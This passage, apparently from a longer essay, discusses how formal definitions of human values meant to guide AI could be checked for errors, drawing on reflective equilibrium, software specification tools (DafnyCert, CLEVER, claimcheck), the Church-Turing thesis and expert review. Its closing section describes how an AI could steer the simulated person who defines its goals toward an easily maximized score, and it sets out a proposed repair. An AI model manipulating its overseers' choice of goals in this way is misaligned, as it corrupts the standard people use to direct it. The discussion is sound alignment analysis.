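- Philosophers often support a theory of reference by showing that it gets familiar moral cases right, so they have already assumed some of the moral claims that the argument is supposed to establish. Hambly and Yeo compare this to visitors at a zoo who see a striped animal and conclude that it is a zebra. They can't go on to infer that it isn't a painted mule, because they had to assume this when they took the stripes as evidence of a zebra.
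- The judgments about familiar cases already support the moral conclusion directly. Going through a theory of reference adds nothing to that support.

Their second and third reasons suggest that if people accept Ku's theory because its moral results look right, her check gives them little new reason to trust those results. Her position may be somewhat better than that. Hambly and Yeo allow that their first two objections may not apply to a theory on which "right" refers to whatever plays the appropriate role in ordinary morality after debate and criticism, and Ku's definition also relies on values after reflection. But nobody has carried out the reflection she describes, so it can't yet justify anything.

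The zebra objection also applies only when the support for a theory comes from moral cases. Ku's theory is meant to cover every concept, so people could in principle test it on words like "cup" and "kidney", where they already know what the words refer to. That would be an external, non-circular check on the theory of concepts. But a theory that passed this test could still be wrong about "ought", especially in disputed cases, where there is no agreed answer to compare with.

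### Reflective equilibrium

Philosophers have long relied on methods that look circular. Another encyclopedia entry, *Reflective Equilibrium*, describes Nelson Goodman's 1955 account of how logic is justified. He held that an inference is justified if it follows valid rules, and that the rules are justified if they fit the inferences people accept. Goodman admitted that this "looks flagrantly circular" but defended it.

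Rawls applied the idea to ethics. A person starts with her considered judgments, looks for principles that would explain them, and adjusts both until they agree. In the wide version of the method, she also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant theories from other fields. Suppose she thinks that parents may favor their children but that officials shouldn't hire their relatives. She is drawn to the principle that everyone deserves equal concern, which explains the second judgment but conflicts with the first. She might limit the principle to public office or give up her view about parents.

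Because either side can be revised, the method suits an idealized value definition better than a test with fixed answers would. But this also makes its result weaker, since a conflict shows that the person has to change something without showing what.

Ellis and McBrayer (2019), in *A Phenomenal Defense of Reflective Equilibrium*, name two main objections to the method, which are that it is circular and that a process which starts with bad judgments will end with bad judgments. The philosopher Norman Daniels proposed a rule that helps with circularity, under which a background theory should draw its support from judgments other than the ones that already support the moral principle in question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who believes that nobody should be very badly off. To support this, he argues that nobody should suffer except through their own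 choices, and that nobody is responsible for their choices. But his only reason for denying responsibility is that he thinks nobody should be very badly off, so his theory adds no support for that belief.

Daniels's rule gives a fair way to use Ku's check. If her theory of concepts worked for cups and kidneys, that would support it independently of the moral judgments that made it attractive. The theory's agreement with those judgments would not count a second time.

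Ku suspects that people's criteria amount to something like reflective equilibrium. A definition that describes the same thing creates a further problem, because people would be using their own unfinished reflection to check a formula for finished reflection. Rawls doubted that anyone could complete the process, since it would mean considering every plausible principle and every argument for it. If the formula did describe more complete reflection than its judges had done, they should expect to disagree with some of its results.

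How much the disagreement should worry them depends on how much weight they give their initial judgments. Catherine Elgin thinks initial commitments deserve a presumption in their favor, because a set of beliefs can be made coherent by ignoring whatever doesn't fit. Michael DePaul gives them no priority, and allows that a person may rightly undergo a complete moral conversion. On Elgin's view, the parents' objection counts against the definition until someone gives them a good reason to withdraw it. Her approach seems safer for judging a definition, since a badly wrong definition may still be perfectly coherent.

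### How different software really is

The argument at the start of this section makes software look easier to check than it is. In *Intent Formalization*, Shuvendu Lahiri says that only the user can judge whether a specification is correct, since her intention exists only in her head. If she asks for a program that removes duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, she may want 1, 2, 3, 4, which keeps one copy of each number, or 1, 3, 4, which drops the repeated number entirely, and her request fits both. She may not have thought about the difference until somebody showed her the two lists, much like the mother who had never compared schooling with hunger. Lahiri wants automatic measures of how good a specification is, but they too need something to stand in for the user's intention, such as tests she has approved.

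*The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) discusses a false alarm on October 5, 1960, when an American early-warning station in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack. The designers hadn't predicted that the radar signals would reflect off the rising moon. Smith argued that a proof of correctness would not have helped, because engineers write both the program and its specification in terms of a simplified model of the world. A proof shows only that these two descriptions are consistent with each other, not that the model fits the world, and Smith thought nobody had a theory of how models relate to the world. A simulation wouldn't have revealed the problem either, because engineers would have built it from the same model.

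Smith also asked whose intention a correct program should satisfy. The people want peace, the President thinks this requires a strong defense, the Defense Department thinks a strong defense requires nuclear weapons, and a technician eventually has to write a program that responds to a difference between two and four volts. Perhaps the program should instead satisfy what people looking back twenty years later would say they should have intended, which is already a kind of idealization. Smith also pointed out that the roughly ten million lines of software for the proposed American missile shield would never be fully tested unless there was a nuclear war.

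Software engineers can therefore face unclear intentions, imperfect models and systems they can't try out. Defining human values involves the same problems to a greater degree.

But people at the time could see that the warning was wrong, because the system was new, tensions were not especially high, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. They didn't have to consider whether the system's definition of an attack was better than their own. Lahiri's user has similar authority. If she understands what a program does and says it isn't what she wanted, the specification is wrong, because its purpose was to express what she wanted. If she later changes her mind, the specification has to change too. She loses this authority under an idealized value definition, because she could fully understand a result and reject it, and the definition might still be right.

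Some ordinary software also overrules its users. A program that calculates drug doses may recommend one that a doctor would never have chosen, and the doctor may be wrong. But the doctor can find out by seeing whether the patient recovers. When a value definition overrules the parents, there is no comparable outcome to check.

The difference is therefore one of kind, but it affects only some of a definition's results. Someone can tell Yudkowsky's Fred which box holds the diamond and ask him again. If the definition predicted that he would switch and he doesn't, it was wrong about him. People can also read, argue with their opponents or live with a decision for a year, and someone can compare what they say afterwards with the definition's predictions. These checks weaken as the idealization relies more on changes that no living person could go through, or that people don't agree are improvements.

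So it matters how far the idealization had to go to reach a result. If adding facts about how other children live is enough to produce a result against favoring one's own children, someone can tell real parents those facts and see whether they change their minds. If the result appears only after a thousand years of simulated thought, parents' present objections are still evidence, but nobody knows how much weight to give them.

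## Finding faults that need no outside standard

A definition that contradicts itself is faulty whatever standard of correctness its author had in mind. People can see the contradiction without deciding how much a parent's objection counts. Rushby distinguishes internal consistency from fidelity, and faults like this are failures of consistency. Engineers have good tools for finding them, and most of these tools also work on value definitions.

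### Types, contradictions and empty conditions

The easiest tool to use is a type checker, which rejects code that gives a function the wrong kind of thing, such as a name where it needs a number. In MetaEthical.AI, the step that combines different people's values needs rankings of events in the world, because two people's concepts may not match. A type checker can catch the mistake if a programmer supplies rankings of concepts instead. In *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment*, Ku mentions bug checking as one advantage of writing her theory as code. Writing the code also exposed gaps in the philosophy. Early on, she often found that a component she had expected to define easily needed more philosophical work.

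Contradictions are a greater danger when a definition is a list of requirements. Suppose someone requires an AI to prefer one outcome to another whenever most people do, and also requires its preferences to form a ranking. Three people disagree about what to build on an empty lot:

- Anna prefers a park to a road and a road to a school.
- Ben prefers a road to a school and a school to a park.
- Chloe prefers a school to a park and a park to a road.

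Two of the three prefer the park to the road, two prefer the road to the school, and two prefer the school to the park. No ranking can agree with all three majorities, so the two requirements conflict. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved a more general result about rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more outcomes into one ranking. No such rule can follow unanimous preferences, rank any two outcomes using only how people rank those two, and avoid making one person a dictator. A definition that demands all of this cannot be satisfied, so it is wrong whatever people would value after reflection.

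Definitions written as programs can't introduce a contradiction if each new function uses only itself and functions already defined, and every function that calls itself eventually stops. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) lets people's extrapolated wishes replace the extrapolation process, so anyone who formalized it would have to show that the replacements eventually stop.

A condition can also be impossible to meet. If no input satisfies a specification's precondition, every program satisfies the specification. A definition of human values that counts only the views of people who have considered every possible argument has the same fault, because nobody can consider infinitely many arguments.

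Engineers also prove that a specification has the consequences it should have. For a value definition, one such consequence is that if everyone prefers the park to the road, the combined ranking places the park above the road. Suppose Ku's center of gravity is the ranking that disagrees with people's rankings on the fewest pairs in total. If it placed the road above the park, swapping the two would remove one disagreement with every person, and it would not increase the total number of disagreements about outcomes ranked between them. The swapped ranking would therefore have fewer disagreements, so the original could not have been the center of gravity. This proof covers every possible population, and nobody has to run the program. Choosing which consequences to demand takes some moral judgment, but few people would expect reflection to favor overriding a unanimous preference.

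### Does the definition settle the answer?

A consistent specification can still leave open a question it was meant to settle. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that checks for this. The tool works on programs in Dafny, a language in which programmers write a contract next to the code and an automatic prover checks the code against it.

Suppose *Q*(*x*, *y*) means that the postcondition allows output *y* for input *x*. The set of allowed outputs for *x* is then

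*A*(*x*) = {*y* : *Q*(*x*, *y*)}.

Silva and colleagues call an input admissible if it meets the precondition, and classify specifications as follows.

- A specification is strong if there is at least one admissible input and *A*(*x*) contains exactly one output for every admissible *x*.
- It is weak if *A*(*x*) contains more than one output for some admissible *x*.
- It is vacuous if no input is admissible.
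- It is infeasible if *A*(*x*) is empty for some admissible *x*.

A sorting specification that only requires the output to be in order is weak, and one that allows no output for a list with repeated numbers is infeasible. The classification assumes that programs are deterministic, meaning the same input always gives the same output.

To prove that a specification is strong, the tool writes a short extra program called a harness. The harness calls the original program twice on equal inputs and claims that the two outputs are equal. This may sound trivial, since a deterministic program always gives the same answer to the same question. But when Dafny checks a call, it ignores the code of the program being called and uses only the contract. It therefore has to treat the results as any two outputs the contract allows, and the proof succeeds only if, for every admissible *x* and all *y* and *y*′,

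if *Q*(*x*, *y*) and *Q*(*x*, *y*′), then *y* = *y*′.

A successful proof shows that the contract allows at most one output. The original program, which Dafny has already verified, shows that the contract allows at least one. The tool also tries to derive a contradiction from the precondition and rejects the certificate if it finds one. The prover can miss contradictions, so Silva and colleagues have to assume that the remaining preconditions can be met.

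A failed proof doesn't show that a specification is weak, because the prover may have failed to find a proof that exists. In one example, the contract fixed the length of a list and every element in it, but Dafny still couldn't prove without help that two such lists must be equal. So the tool looks for a certificate of weakness, which consists of a second program and an input. Dafny verifies both programs against the same contract, but they give different outputs on that input. To find a second program, the tool changes the original, keeps the versions that still verify, and compares them on up to 200 inputs.

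One program in the study calculates how many rungs someone has to add to a ladder so that no step is too high. Its specification requires only that the answer not be negative. The tool replaced the whole program with one that always returns 0, and Dafny verified it. For a ladder whose only rung is at height 463, with a maximum step of 1, the original returns 462 and the replacement returns 0. The specification came from a benchmark that had labeled it strong.

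The crude trick of replacing a whole program with a default answer, such as 0 or an empty list, exposed 68.7 percent of a sample of 431 weak specifications.

Silva and colleagues applied the tool to 3,910 verified programs from two benchmarks, and it produced certificates for 3,570 of them (91.3 percent). They completed four more by hand and gave the other 336 to a language model. Nobody has to trust the model, because every certificate must pass the same automatic checker. Of the specifications, 587 were strong and 3,323 were weak. A model was asked to write a weak version for each problem in the larger benchmark, so the 85 percent share of weak specifications doesn't show how common they are in real use.

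The errors in the benchmarks' own labels are more informative. In the larger benchmark's single-program files, a language model had labeled 359 specifications "strong", but 252 of them (70.2 percent) were weak. Human annotators had judged 218 specifications in the smaller benchmark. The certificates contradicted 20 of their labels, and in 19 of those cases the annotators had called a weak specification strong. People evidently find it hard to notice what a specification fails to rule out, even when they are looking for it.

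A specification can be weak without being wrong, because some tasks have several good answers. It can also be strong and still require the wrong output. In the twentieth case, the annotators had called a specification weak, but it allowed exactly one output for each input. Silva and colleagues compared it with the task description and found that this output was wrong. Similarly, a contract that requires removing the last element of a list is as strong as one that requires removing the first.

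A value definition written as a program is strong almost automatically. Ku's program returns one utility function for each input, if it has a rule for breaking ties, and Christiano's returns one number. Both would still return a single result even if their authors had made terrible moral mistakes.

Looking for weakness is more useful in the separate parts of a definition. For example, Ku requires that running a brain and then translating its state into a decision algorithm gives the same result as translating first. An algorithm with a single, unchanging state always passes, because every brain state can translate into that state, but it explains nothing about the person. This algorithm is the counterpart of the program that returns an empty list. Ku's other criteria exclude it, especially the one she calls ambition. Anyone who dropped ambition to simplify her definition would need another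 way to exclude such an algorithm.

### A ranking that leaves out gambles

A definition can also return a single output without settling what an AI should do. In a comment on *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*, the reader who noticed that Ku's first version left out gambles asked how to use its ranking of outcomes to choose between the median outcome and a 50-50 gamble on the best or the worst. Ku replied "Nice catch" and said she would probably have to make the utility functions rank lotteries (gambles with stated probabilities).

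To see the problem, suppose *A* is better than *B* and *B* is better than *C*. Let the utility of *A* be 1, the utility of *C* be 0, and the utility of *B* be some number *b* between them. The expected utility of a coin flip between *A* and *C* is

½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½.

The sure outcome *B* is better than the coin flip if *b* is 0.9 and worse if *b* is 0.1. Both values give the ranking *A*, *B*, *C*, so the ranking alone can't determine the choice.

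Most people would give up a certain ten dollars for a coin flip between a million dollars and nothing. Almost everyone would refuse a coin flip between a million dollars and death if the alternative were simply to win nothing. Two AIs could follow Ku's ranking perfectly and still make opposite choices about such gambles, so the ranking is too weak to determine what an AI should choose. Most of an AI's choices are gambles, because it can rarely be certain what its actions will lead to.

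Economists had faced this problem long before. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern started from preferences between lotteries and derived a utility function from them (Mongin and Pivato 2018). In the example, someone could consider a gamble that gives *A* with probability *p* and *C* otherwise, and ask what value of *p* would make it exactly as good as *B*. The gamble's expected utility is *p*, so *b* = *p*.

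After this repair, the rest of the program also has to determine how a brain ranks gambles. The derivation works only if those preferences satisfy certain axioms. People's preferences may not, in which case the program needs a way to correct them. The resulting numbers also have no common scale, which raises a new question about fairness. Anna's utilities would describe her preferences equally well if they were all multiplied by ten, but a program that adds up people's utilities would then give her ten times as much influence.

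The reader could find this fault by noticing that the definition gave no answer where an AI would need one, without knowing which gambles people would accept after ideal reflection. If Ku's rule had ranked gambles badly, the same question would have had an answer, and nothing in the definition would have shown that the answer was bad.

### A definition accepted without an answer key

Mathematicians agreed that a formal definition of computation captured the informal idea, although they had no list of right answers to check it against, so the same might be possible for values.

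The informal idea is an effective method, such as long division. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* describes it as a finite set of exact instructions that a person could follow with pencil and paper, without insight, to get the result in finitely many steps. In the 1930s, logicians proposed three quite different definitions of the functions that people can calculate by such methods.

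- Alonzo Church and his student Stephen Kleene defined a function as lambda-definable if repeated substitution of symbols produces its values.
- Kurt Gödel and Jacques Herbrand defined recursive functions, whose values follow from a set of equations.
- Alan Turing described a simple machine that reads and writes symbols on a paper tape.

Church and Kleene proved that the lambda-definable functions are exactly the recursive ones. Turing had been working independently, and proved that his machines compute the same functions. Later definitions, some very different, also turned out to be equivalent. The Church-Turing thesis is the claim that this class contains every function for which there is an effective method.

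The proofs of equivalence show that the definitions agree with each other, but they could all agree and still be wrong. The logician Emil Post objected in 1936 that Church had presented a hypothesis as a definition, which "blinds us to the need of its continual verification". Gödel called Church's proposal "thoroughly unsatisfactory" and, according to Kleene, seems to have accepted the thesis only after seeing Turing's work.

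Turing analyzed what a person does when calculating. The person can distinguish only finitely many symbols, see only a limited number of squares of paper at once, and be in only finitely many relevant states of mind. Any change to the symbols breaks down into changes to one square at a time. Turing argued that a machine can do anything a person can do within these limits. Anyone who has done long division can check these assumptions against their own experience.

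People could also test the thesis against cases, because they can recognize an effective method when someone shows them one. This gave them a one-sided test oracle, since seeing a method proves that a function is calculable, but nobody could tell just by looking at a function that no method existed. A single effective method that no Turing machine could carry out would have refuted the thesis. Every function that people have found an effective method for and investigated has turned out to be computable by a Turing machine.

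Computation is therefore a weaker precedent than it first appears. The Church-Turing thesis had several kinds of support, including equivalence proofs, an analysis that people could check against experience, and cases that might have refuted it. An idealized value definition lacks such cases where they matter most, because parents, for example, can't tell just by looking at a proposed change in their values whether it is an improvement.

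### Squeezing arguments

The logician Georg Kreisel got closer to proof with a three-step argument showing that an informal concept *I* covers exactly the same things as a precise one. Dean and Kurokawa (2021) note in *On the methodology of informal rigour* that his argument still plays a role in debates about logical validity.

1. Find a precise condition *S* that is clearly sufficient, so that everything that meets *S* falls under *I*.
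2. Find a precise condition *N* that is clearly necessary, so that everything that falls under *I* meets *N*.
3. Prove that everything that meets *N* also meets *S*.

If |*X*| is the set of things that fall under *X*, the steps give

|*S*| ⊆ |*I*| ⊆ |*N*| ⊆ |*S*|.

All three sets must then be the same. The first two steps alone don't achieve much. For example, everyone over seven feet is tall and everyone tall is over five feet, but that doesn't settle which people between those heights are tall.

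Kreisel closed the gap for logical validity. Peter Smith explains how in *Squeezing arguments* (2010), using arguments in first-order logic, the standard logic of words like "all", "some" and "not". Informally, an argument is valid if no interpretation of its non-logical words makes its premises true and its conclusion false. The sufficient condition *S* is that the argument has a proof in a standard system. Each rule of the system preserves truth, so an argument with a proof is valid. The necessary condition *N* is that the argument has no counterexample among the natural numbers. Take the argument that all dogs are mammals and Rex is a mammal, so Rex is a dog. If "dog" means "multiple of 4", "mammal" means "even number" and "Rex" means 6, the premises are true and the conclusion is false, so the argument isn't valid. Finally, a theorem of logic shows that any argument without a counterexample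 among the natural numbers has a proof.

Unlike the theorem, the first two steps aren't mathematics. Chow (2016), in *Counterfactuals in relative computability theory*, points out that someone still has to affirm that the informal concept lies between the two precise ones. Peter Smith adds that the everyday idea of validity is too vague for Kreisel's argument. For example, people can be inclined to say either that "the cup contains water" validly implies "the cup contains H₂O" or that it doesn't. The argument begins only after someone has sharpened the everyday idea into one particular informal notion, and there were other reasonable ways to sharpen it.

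Peter Smith believes that a squeezing argument can also establish the Church-Turing thesis, once someone has sharpened "computable" in a similar way. *In Defense of the Unprovability of the Church-Turing Thesis* rejects this. In *Church's Thesis and the Conceptual Analysis of Computability*, Rescorla (2007) accepts the thesis but thinks that attempts to turn Turing's work into an analysis of the concept of computability are subtly circular. So a formal definition can pick out the right things without explaining the concept, which might be good enough for an AI that has to act on a definition of human values.

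Values seem hard to squeeze in the same way. Suppose the informal concept is a change that improves what a person wants. A plausible sufficient condition is that the change comes from learning a relevant fact and the person approves of it both before and after. A plausible necessary condition is that it doesn't come from injury or deception. The vegetarian who starts eating meat after a year on a farm may meet the necessary condition but not the sufficient one, if she would have been appalled by the change beforehand. Closing the gap between the two conditions would require proving that everyone approves in advance of any change that doesn't come from injury or deception, which is plainly false.

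The two conditions can still expose some errors. A definition is wrong if it leaves out what Fred would choose once he learned where the diamond was, or if it counts a blow to the head as moral progress. But the conditions don't settle most disputed results, including the one about parents.

The harder problem is sharpening the everyday idea before formalizing it. Logicians could agree to study methods that a person can follow without insight, even if "computable" had other meanings. People who disagree about whether values depend on present judgments, ideal reflection or moral facts haven't settled which informal notion to formalize.

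### Would independent value definitions agree?

Even without a squeezing argument, we might trust value definitions more if several people wrote them separately and the definitions gave the same results. The evidence would be weaker than it was for computation, where mathematicians proved that the definitions agree on every function. Nobody can run Ku's or Christiano's definition, and a proof that they are equivalent would have to cover centuries of simulated human thought. At best, someone might show that they agree on a few questions.

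How much this agreement would be worth depends on whether the definitions make the same mistakes. Suppose two definitions each have an 80 percent chance of being right about a yes-or-no question. If their errors are independent, both are right with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and both are wrong with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. When they agree, the probability that they are right is

0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04) ≈ 0.94.

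If they always make the same mistakes, they always agree, so their agreement provides no evidence and the probability stays at 0.8. The 80 percent is invented, but the same would be true of any other figure.

The existing definitions are far from independent. Ku describes her work as a response to a set of related views around the institutes associated with Yudkowsky and Bostrom, including the view that a theory of what values are is more promising than a list of moral principles. Christiano was formalizing an approach that Bostrom had named. Both definitions start with individual brains and extrapolate what those people would think. If some values exist only in relationships or traditions, and a model of separate brains can't capture them, both definitions could leave them out. Their agreement would then be better evidence of their common starting point than of what humans value.

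The definitions of computation also shared assumptions. All of them ignored limits on time and paper, for example, which did no harm because the logicians were asking what people could calculate in principle. But the assumptions that definitions of values share are often the ones in dispute. Agreement among these definitions would be more convincing if they came from people who disagreed about whether individual reflection is the right standard, and who hadn't adjusted their work to match each other's.

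Ku's design allows a smaller test of the same kind. In *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment*, she calls her work a scaffold and suggests that someone who disagrees with one component could replace it with a different philosophical theory. If a result stays the same under many such replacements, it doesn't depend on any one of those theories. Gödel admired Turing's definition for a similar reason: it didn't depend on the choice of formalism. Ku's combination rule fails a simple version of this test, since listing two colors of road markings as separate outcomes can change the compromise.

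Disagreement can be more informative than agreement. If two definitions are meant to capture the same person's values and give opposite answers about whether she should favor her own children, at least one is wrong, assuming the question has a single answer. But definitions of different people's values needn't agree. Some philosophers hold that moral facts consist of what a community of ideal advisors would prefer, and Adler (2016), in *Aggregating Moral Preferences*, asks whether such advisors could still rank the same options differently. If they could, Christiano's definition, which starts with one person, and Ku's, which combines many, might give different answers without either being wrong.

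## Having competent people review the definition

People usually look for errors by having someone who knows the subject read the text, rather than by comparing definitions with each other. Programming shows how well such review works when nobody doubts that the reviewers are competent.

CLEVER is a set of 161 small programming exercises, published in 2025 at a leading machine-learning conference. Each exercise has a description in English, some examples, and a specification that a person wrote in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. An AI system has to write its own specification from the English description, without seeing the human one, and then prove the two equivalent.

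Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, ran three AI systems on all 161 exercises. When a system concluded that two specifications were not equivalent, it had to justify this with an argument or a counterexample. It could report an error, meaning that a specification contradicted the English description or the test cases. It could also report that both specifications were reasonable readings of an ambiguous description.

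By this standard, 80 of the 161 human-written specifications were arguably wrong. Another 13 were sound, but the description could also be read differently from how the human author had read it. The best of the three systems produced these verdicts, and Sosso and colleagues inspected its reasoning. They then sent every finding to the CLEVER team, which accepted them all and is correcting the exercises.

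In 48 of the 80 cases, the author had made a slip in Lean. The most common was to write "*P* and *Q*" instead of "if *P* then *Q*". For example, suppose a program has to return the largest number in a list if the list isn't empty. Written with "and", the specification also requires that the list isn't empty, so no output is acceptable for an empty list. In 21 specifications, the author had misinterpreted the English.

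Trying to prove programs correct exposed only about half of the flawed specifications. For 34 of the flawed exercises, the best system wrote a program and proved that it met the flawed specification.

CLEVER had errors in half of its specifications, even though the people who wrote them knew Lean and had every reason to be careful. They agreed about every error once somebody pointed it out. Both sides could look at the English description and the test cases, and anyone who doubted the finding about the largest number could try an empty list.

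Distinguishing an error from a different reading was harder, even though a programmer can explain these exercises in a few sentences. All three systems flagged the ambiguity in only 8 of the 13 ambiguous exercises. One system reported errors in 8 specifications that the audit had found sound, and 5 of those were for ambiguous exercises. Asking the best system to write out every reasonable reading barely helped. It produced 290 specifications for 105 exercises, and only 15 were equivalent to the human version.

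### Reading a definition without knowing what it should say

Reviewers who know what a specification is meant to require may assume that it does. The readers who missed the gap in the sorting specifications knew what sorting was and filled in the missing condition in their heads.

Amster and colleagues designed their tool, claimcheck, to prevent this. One language model receives only the formal specification, with any context needed to read it, and describes in English what it guarantees. A second model receives this description and the original requirement, but not the specification, and decides whether the two match. Given the contract that was supposed to remove the first element of a list, the first model reported that the contract kept everything except the last element. The first model couldn't repeat the requirement because it had never seen it, and the second model detected the mismatch.

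The test set has 3,234 pairs of requirements and formal texts, in four formal languages. Many test sets of this kind consist of correct pairs and deliberately damaged ones, so a model can do well just by noticing signs of editing. To prevent this, about a third of the pairs contain a formal text that Amster and colleagues rewrote without changing its meaning. They scored each method by averaging two rates:

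score = ½ × (share of faithful texts accepted + share of unfaithful texts rejected).

A method that accepts everything scores 50 percent. On Dafny contracts, claimcheck accepted 91.7 percent of the faithful texts and rejected 94.5 percent of the unfaithful ones, so its score was 93.1 percent. For comparison, a single model saw the requirement and the formal text together, either without help or with a list of harmless rewrites and typical mistakes. The scores, in percent, were:

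| Language | Single model | Single model with list | claimcheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean | 79.7 | 83.2 | 87.9 |
| Isabelle | 81.5 | 85.3 | 91.3 |
| Rocq | 79.6 | 83.0 | 88.0 |
| Dafny | 84.0 | 88.9 | 93.1 |

Claimcheck's rejection rate for unfaithful texts was 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points higher when the first model could not see the requirement.

But most of claimcheck's advantage over the single model with the list came from raising fewer false alarms. On Lean it rejected 88.4 percent of the unfaithful texts, compared with 95.9 percent for the single model with the list. Someone whose main fear is approving a bad definition might therefore prefer the single model with the list, despite its lower average score. When Amster and colleagues used the strongest judge they tried, a version of claimcheck that also showed the judge the formal text did about as well as the single model with the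 list. They also cite an earlier comparison in which translating back into English did worse than showing one model both texts. That comparison used statements that a model had written instead of deliberately damaged ones.

### What the requirement would be

To use claimcheck on a value definition, someone would need a requirement in English to compare it with. The easiest to get is the author's own account. A model that had never read Ku's summaries could describe a part of her code, and another could compare that description with her summary of the part. This might catch slips like the 48 in CLEVER. But her program is much longer than anything in the test set, so reviewers would have to check it in pieces and could miss errors in how the pieces fit together. Even a perfect match would show only that the code expresses Ku's theory.

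A more independent requirement is Yudkowsky's description of what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. But competent reviewers could disagree about what this means. One might think "knew more" includes knowing what hunger feels like, while another might think it covers only facts that someone could write down. In CLEVER, test cases sometimes settled such questions, but here the reviewers would first have to agree on the right answers to some cases, and they might disagree about those for the same reason.

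The requirement could also be a person's own statement of what she values. Suppose a mother writes that her children come first, but according to the blind translation, the definition gives them the same weight as other people's children. The second model would correctly report a mismatch, but an idealized definition can depart from what she says now. Her statement can serve as the requirement only for the part of the definition that describes her present values.

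Human reviewers can use the method without a language model. Someone who has just read a persuasive explanation of a formula will probably think the formula matches it. It would be better if at least one reviewer read the formula first and wrote down what an AI following it would do. Another reviewer could then compare this description with the author's explanation.

### Acceptance by a community

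*Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) describes how mathematicians come to accept new results without an answer key. A mathematician with a new proof explains it to colleagues, circulates a draft, and sends a polished version to referees. If the referees accept it, readers restate it in their own terms, and some find other proofs, generalize the theorem, use it, or connect it with another field. Mathematicians come to believe the theorem as it survives this process, and they find many errors along the way. For example, Kempe's 1879 proof that four colors are enough for any map stood for eleven years before Heawood found a fatal flaw in it.

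De Millo and colleagues expected formal verification to fail because nobody would want to read the long, tedious proofs. They also predicted that a complex real-life program would never pass an automatic verifier. That second prediction was too pessimistic, since engineers have now verified a compiler and the core of an operating system.

Two of their other arguments apply directly to value definitions. The first, which Rushby also makes, is that no proof can cover the step from an informal requirement to a formal text. The second is that checking a program against its specification is less useful once people have adjusted each to fit the other. Similarly, if an author keeps changing a value definition until reviewers like its answers, the reviewers' approval is weak evidence that the definition will give right answers to other questions.

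People can take a value definition through the early stages of the mathematicians' process by explaining it to each other, restating it, and connecting it with economics or the philosophy of mind. The later stages depend on people using it. De Millo and colleagues note that engineers trust the equations for stress partly because they see bridges that stand. Nobody can run Ku's program or Christiano's, so neither has a similar record of success.

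Complicated definitions may also get too little attention. De Millo and colleagues quote an estimate that mathematicians published 200,000 theorems a year, only a tiny fraction of which any sizable group came to understand and believe. The theorems that attract readers are usually easy to state. Christiano's definition fits in a paragraph, but reviewing all of Ku's would require knowledge of causal models, theories of reference, Kolmogorov complexity and voting rules. If nobody has found a flaw in one of its more obscure parts, that may be because hardly anyone has looked.

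Mathematicians can also agree that somebody is wrong before they know who. Two groups, one American and one Japanese, once announced contradictory results about the same object. They exchanged proofs, and neither could find a mistake in the other's. A third group then produced a new proof that supported the Americans, and the Japanese group reconsidered its own. Everyone involved accepted that at least one proof was wrong and that a third proof was relevant evidence, and they agreed on who was qualified to provide one.

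### Who the experts are

It is much less clear who is qualified to review a value definition. Programmers can judge the code, and neuroscientists can say whether the model of a brain leaves out something important. But Ku's program also has to decide whether a woman who becomes more forgiving after her father's death has learned something or has just been worn down by grief. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone is an expert on questions like this.

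There is a good case that moral philosophers are competent to review a formal definition of human values. They know the main arguments and the objections to them, and they have years of practice in finding counterexamples to moral principles. They also have time to think about questions that most people consider only in a crisis. It would be surprising if none of this improved their moral judgment.

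The main objection is that nobody can check whether the reviewers are competent. People who know nothing about weather can check a forecaster's record by seeing whether it rained on about 70 percent of the days given a 70 percent chance of rain. To score a moral philosopher in the same way, they would already need to know the right moral answers. So people tend to recognize good moral judgment by its agreement with their own. Skill in argument doesn't prove good judgment either, because it also helps people defend views they would be better off giving up.

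Researchers can test whether moral judgments respond to something irrelevant even if they don't know the right answers. In studies published in 2012 and 2015, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman gave moral dilemmas to professional philosophers and to people without philosophical training, and varied the order of the dilemmas. In one dilemma, someone can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. In another, the only way to save the five is to push a man into its path. People who had just read about pushing the man tended to judge diverting the trolley more harshly.

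The philosophers were affected by the order in which they read two stories about as much as everyone else was. Experts should be less affected, because the order is no reason to think that an action in either story is right or wrong. In the later study, neither familiarity with the dilemmas nor a pause to consider other ways of describing them made a noticeable difference.

These experiments measured verdicts on a few cases chosen for their difficulty. They don't show that philosophers are poor at finding a gap in an argument over several months, which is a large part of reviewing. But reviewers of a value definition would also have to judge difficult cases, and their verdicts may depend partly on which case they saw first. An organizer could at least give the cases to different reviewers in different orders and discount the verdicts that change with the order.

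A panel's overall verdict may depend on who is on it. In David Bourget and David Chalmers's PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, no family of ethical theories has had majority support, whether it judges actions mainly by their results, by duties, or by the character they express. Most respondents lean toward moral realism, but a substantial minority reject it. So philosophers would judge a value definition by different standards of correctness, and two equally distinguished panels could disagree about whether it was right.

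Philosophers can still be useful reviewers, because supporters of rival theories agree about many cases. Hardly any of them would defend a lottery that lets 1 percent of people threaten everyone else with hell. They can also point out that an argument is invalid or that a term has two meanings, and people who disagree about ethics can check both claims. A philosopher's opinion that a definition gives the right answer in a disputed case is harder to use. It is still evidence, but a different philosopher might have said the opposite.

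### A review that led to a repair

Readers have already reviewed Christiano's and Ku's proposals informally in online discussions. Such a review worked well when readers raised the worry that an AI could influence the person in Christiano's definition.

Suppose the simulated person is choosing which of two scores the AI will try to maximize. One measures how well people's lives go, and the other is easy for an AI to maximize. She may think about what the AI would do under each. If so, her choice depends partly on how the AI behaves, and the AI has a reason to behave in whatever way makes her choose the easy score. It can influence her without sending her a message, as long as she can predict its behavior.

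The reader who raised this first asked whether it was likely, and later called it a strong argument against the whole approach. Another participant replied that the program containing the person should start without any input from the AI and shouldn't run a copy of the AI inside itself. The people in the simulation would have to avoid running other dangerous AIs anyway, so ruling out a copy of this one added no new kind of problem.

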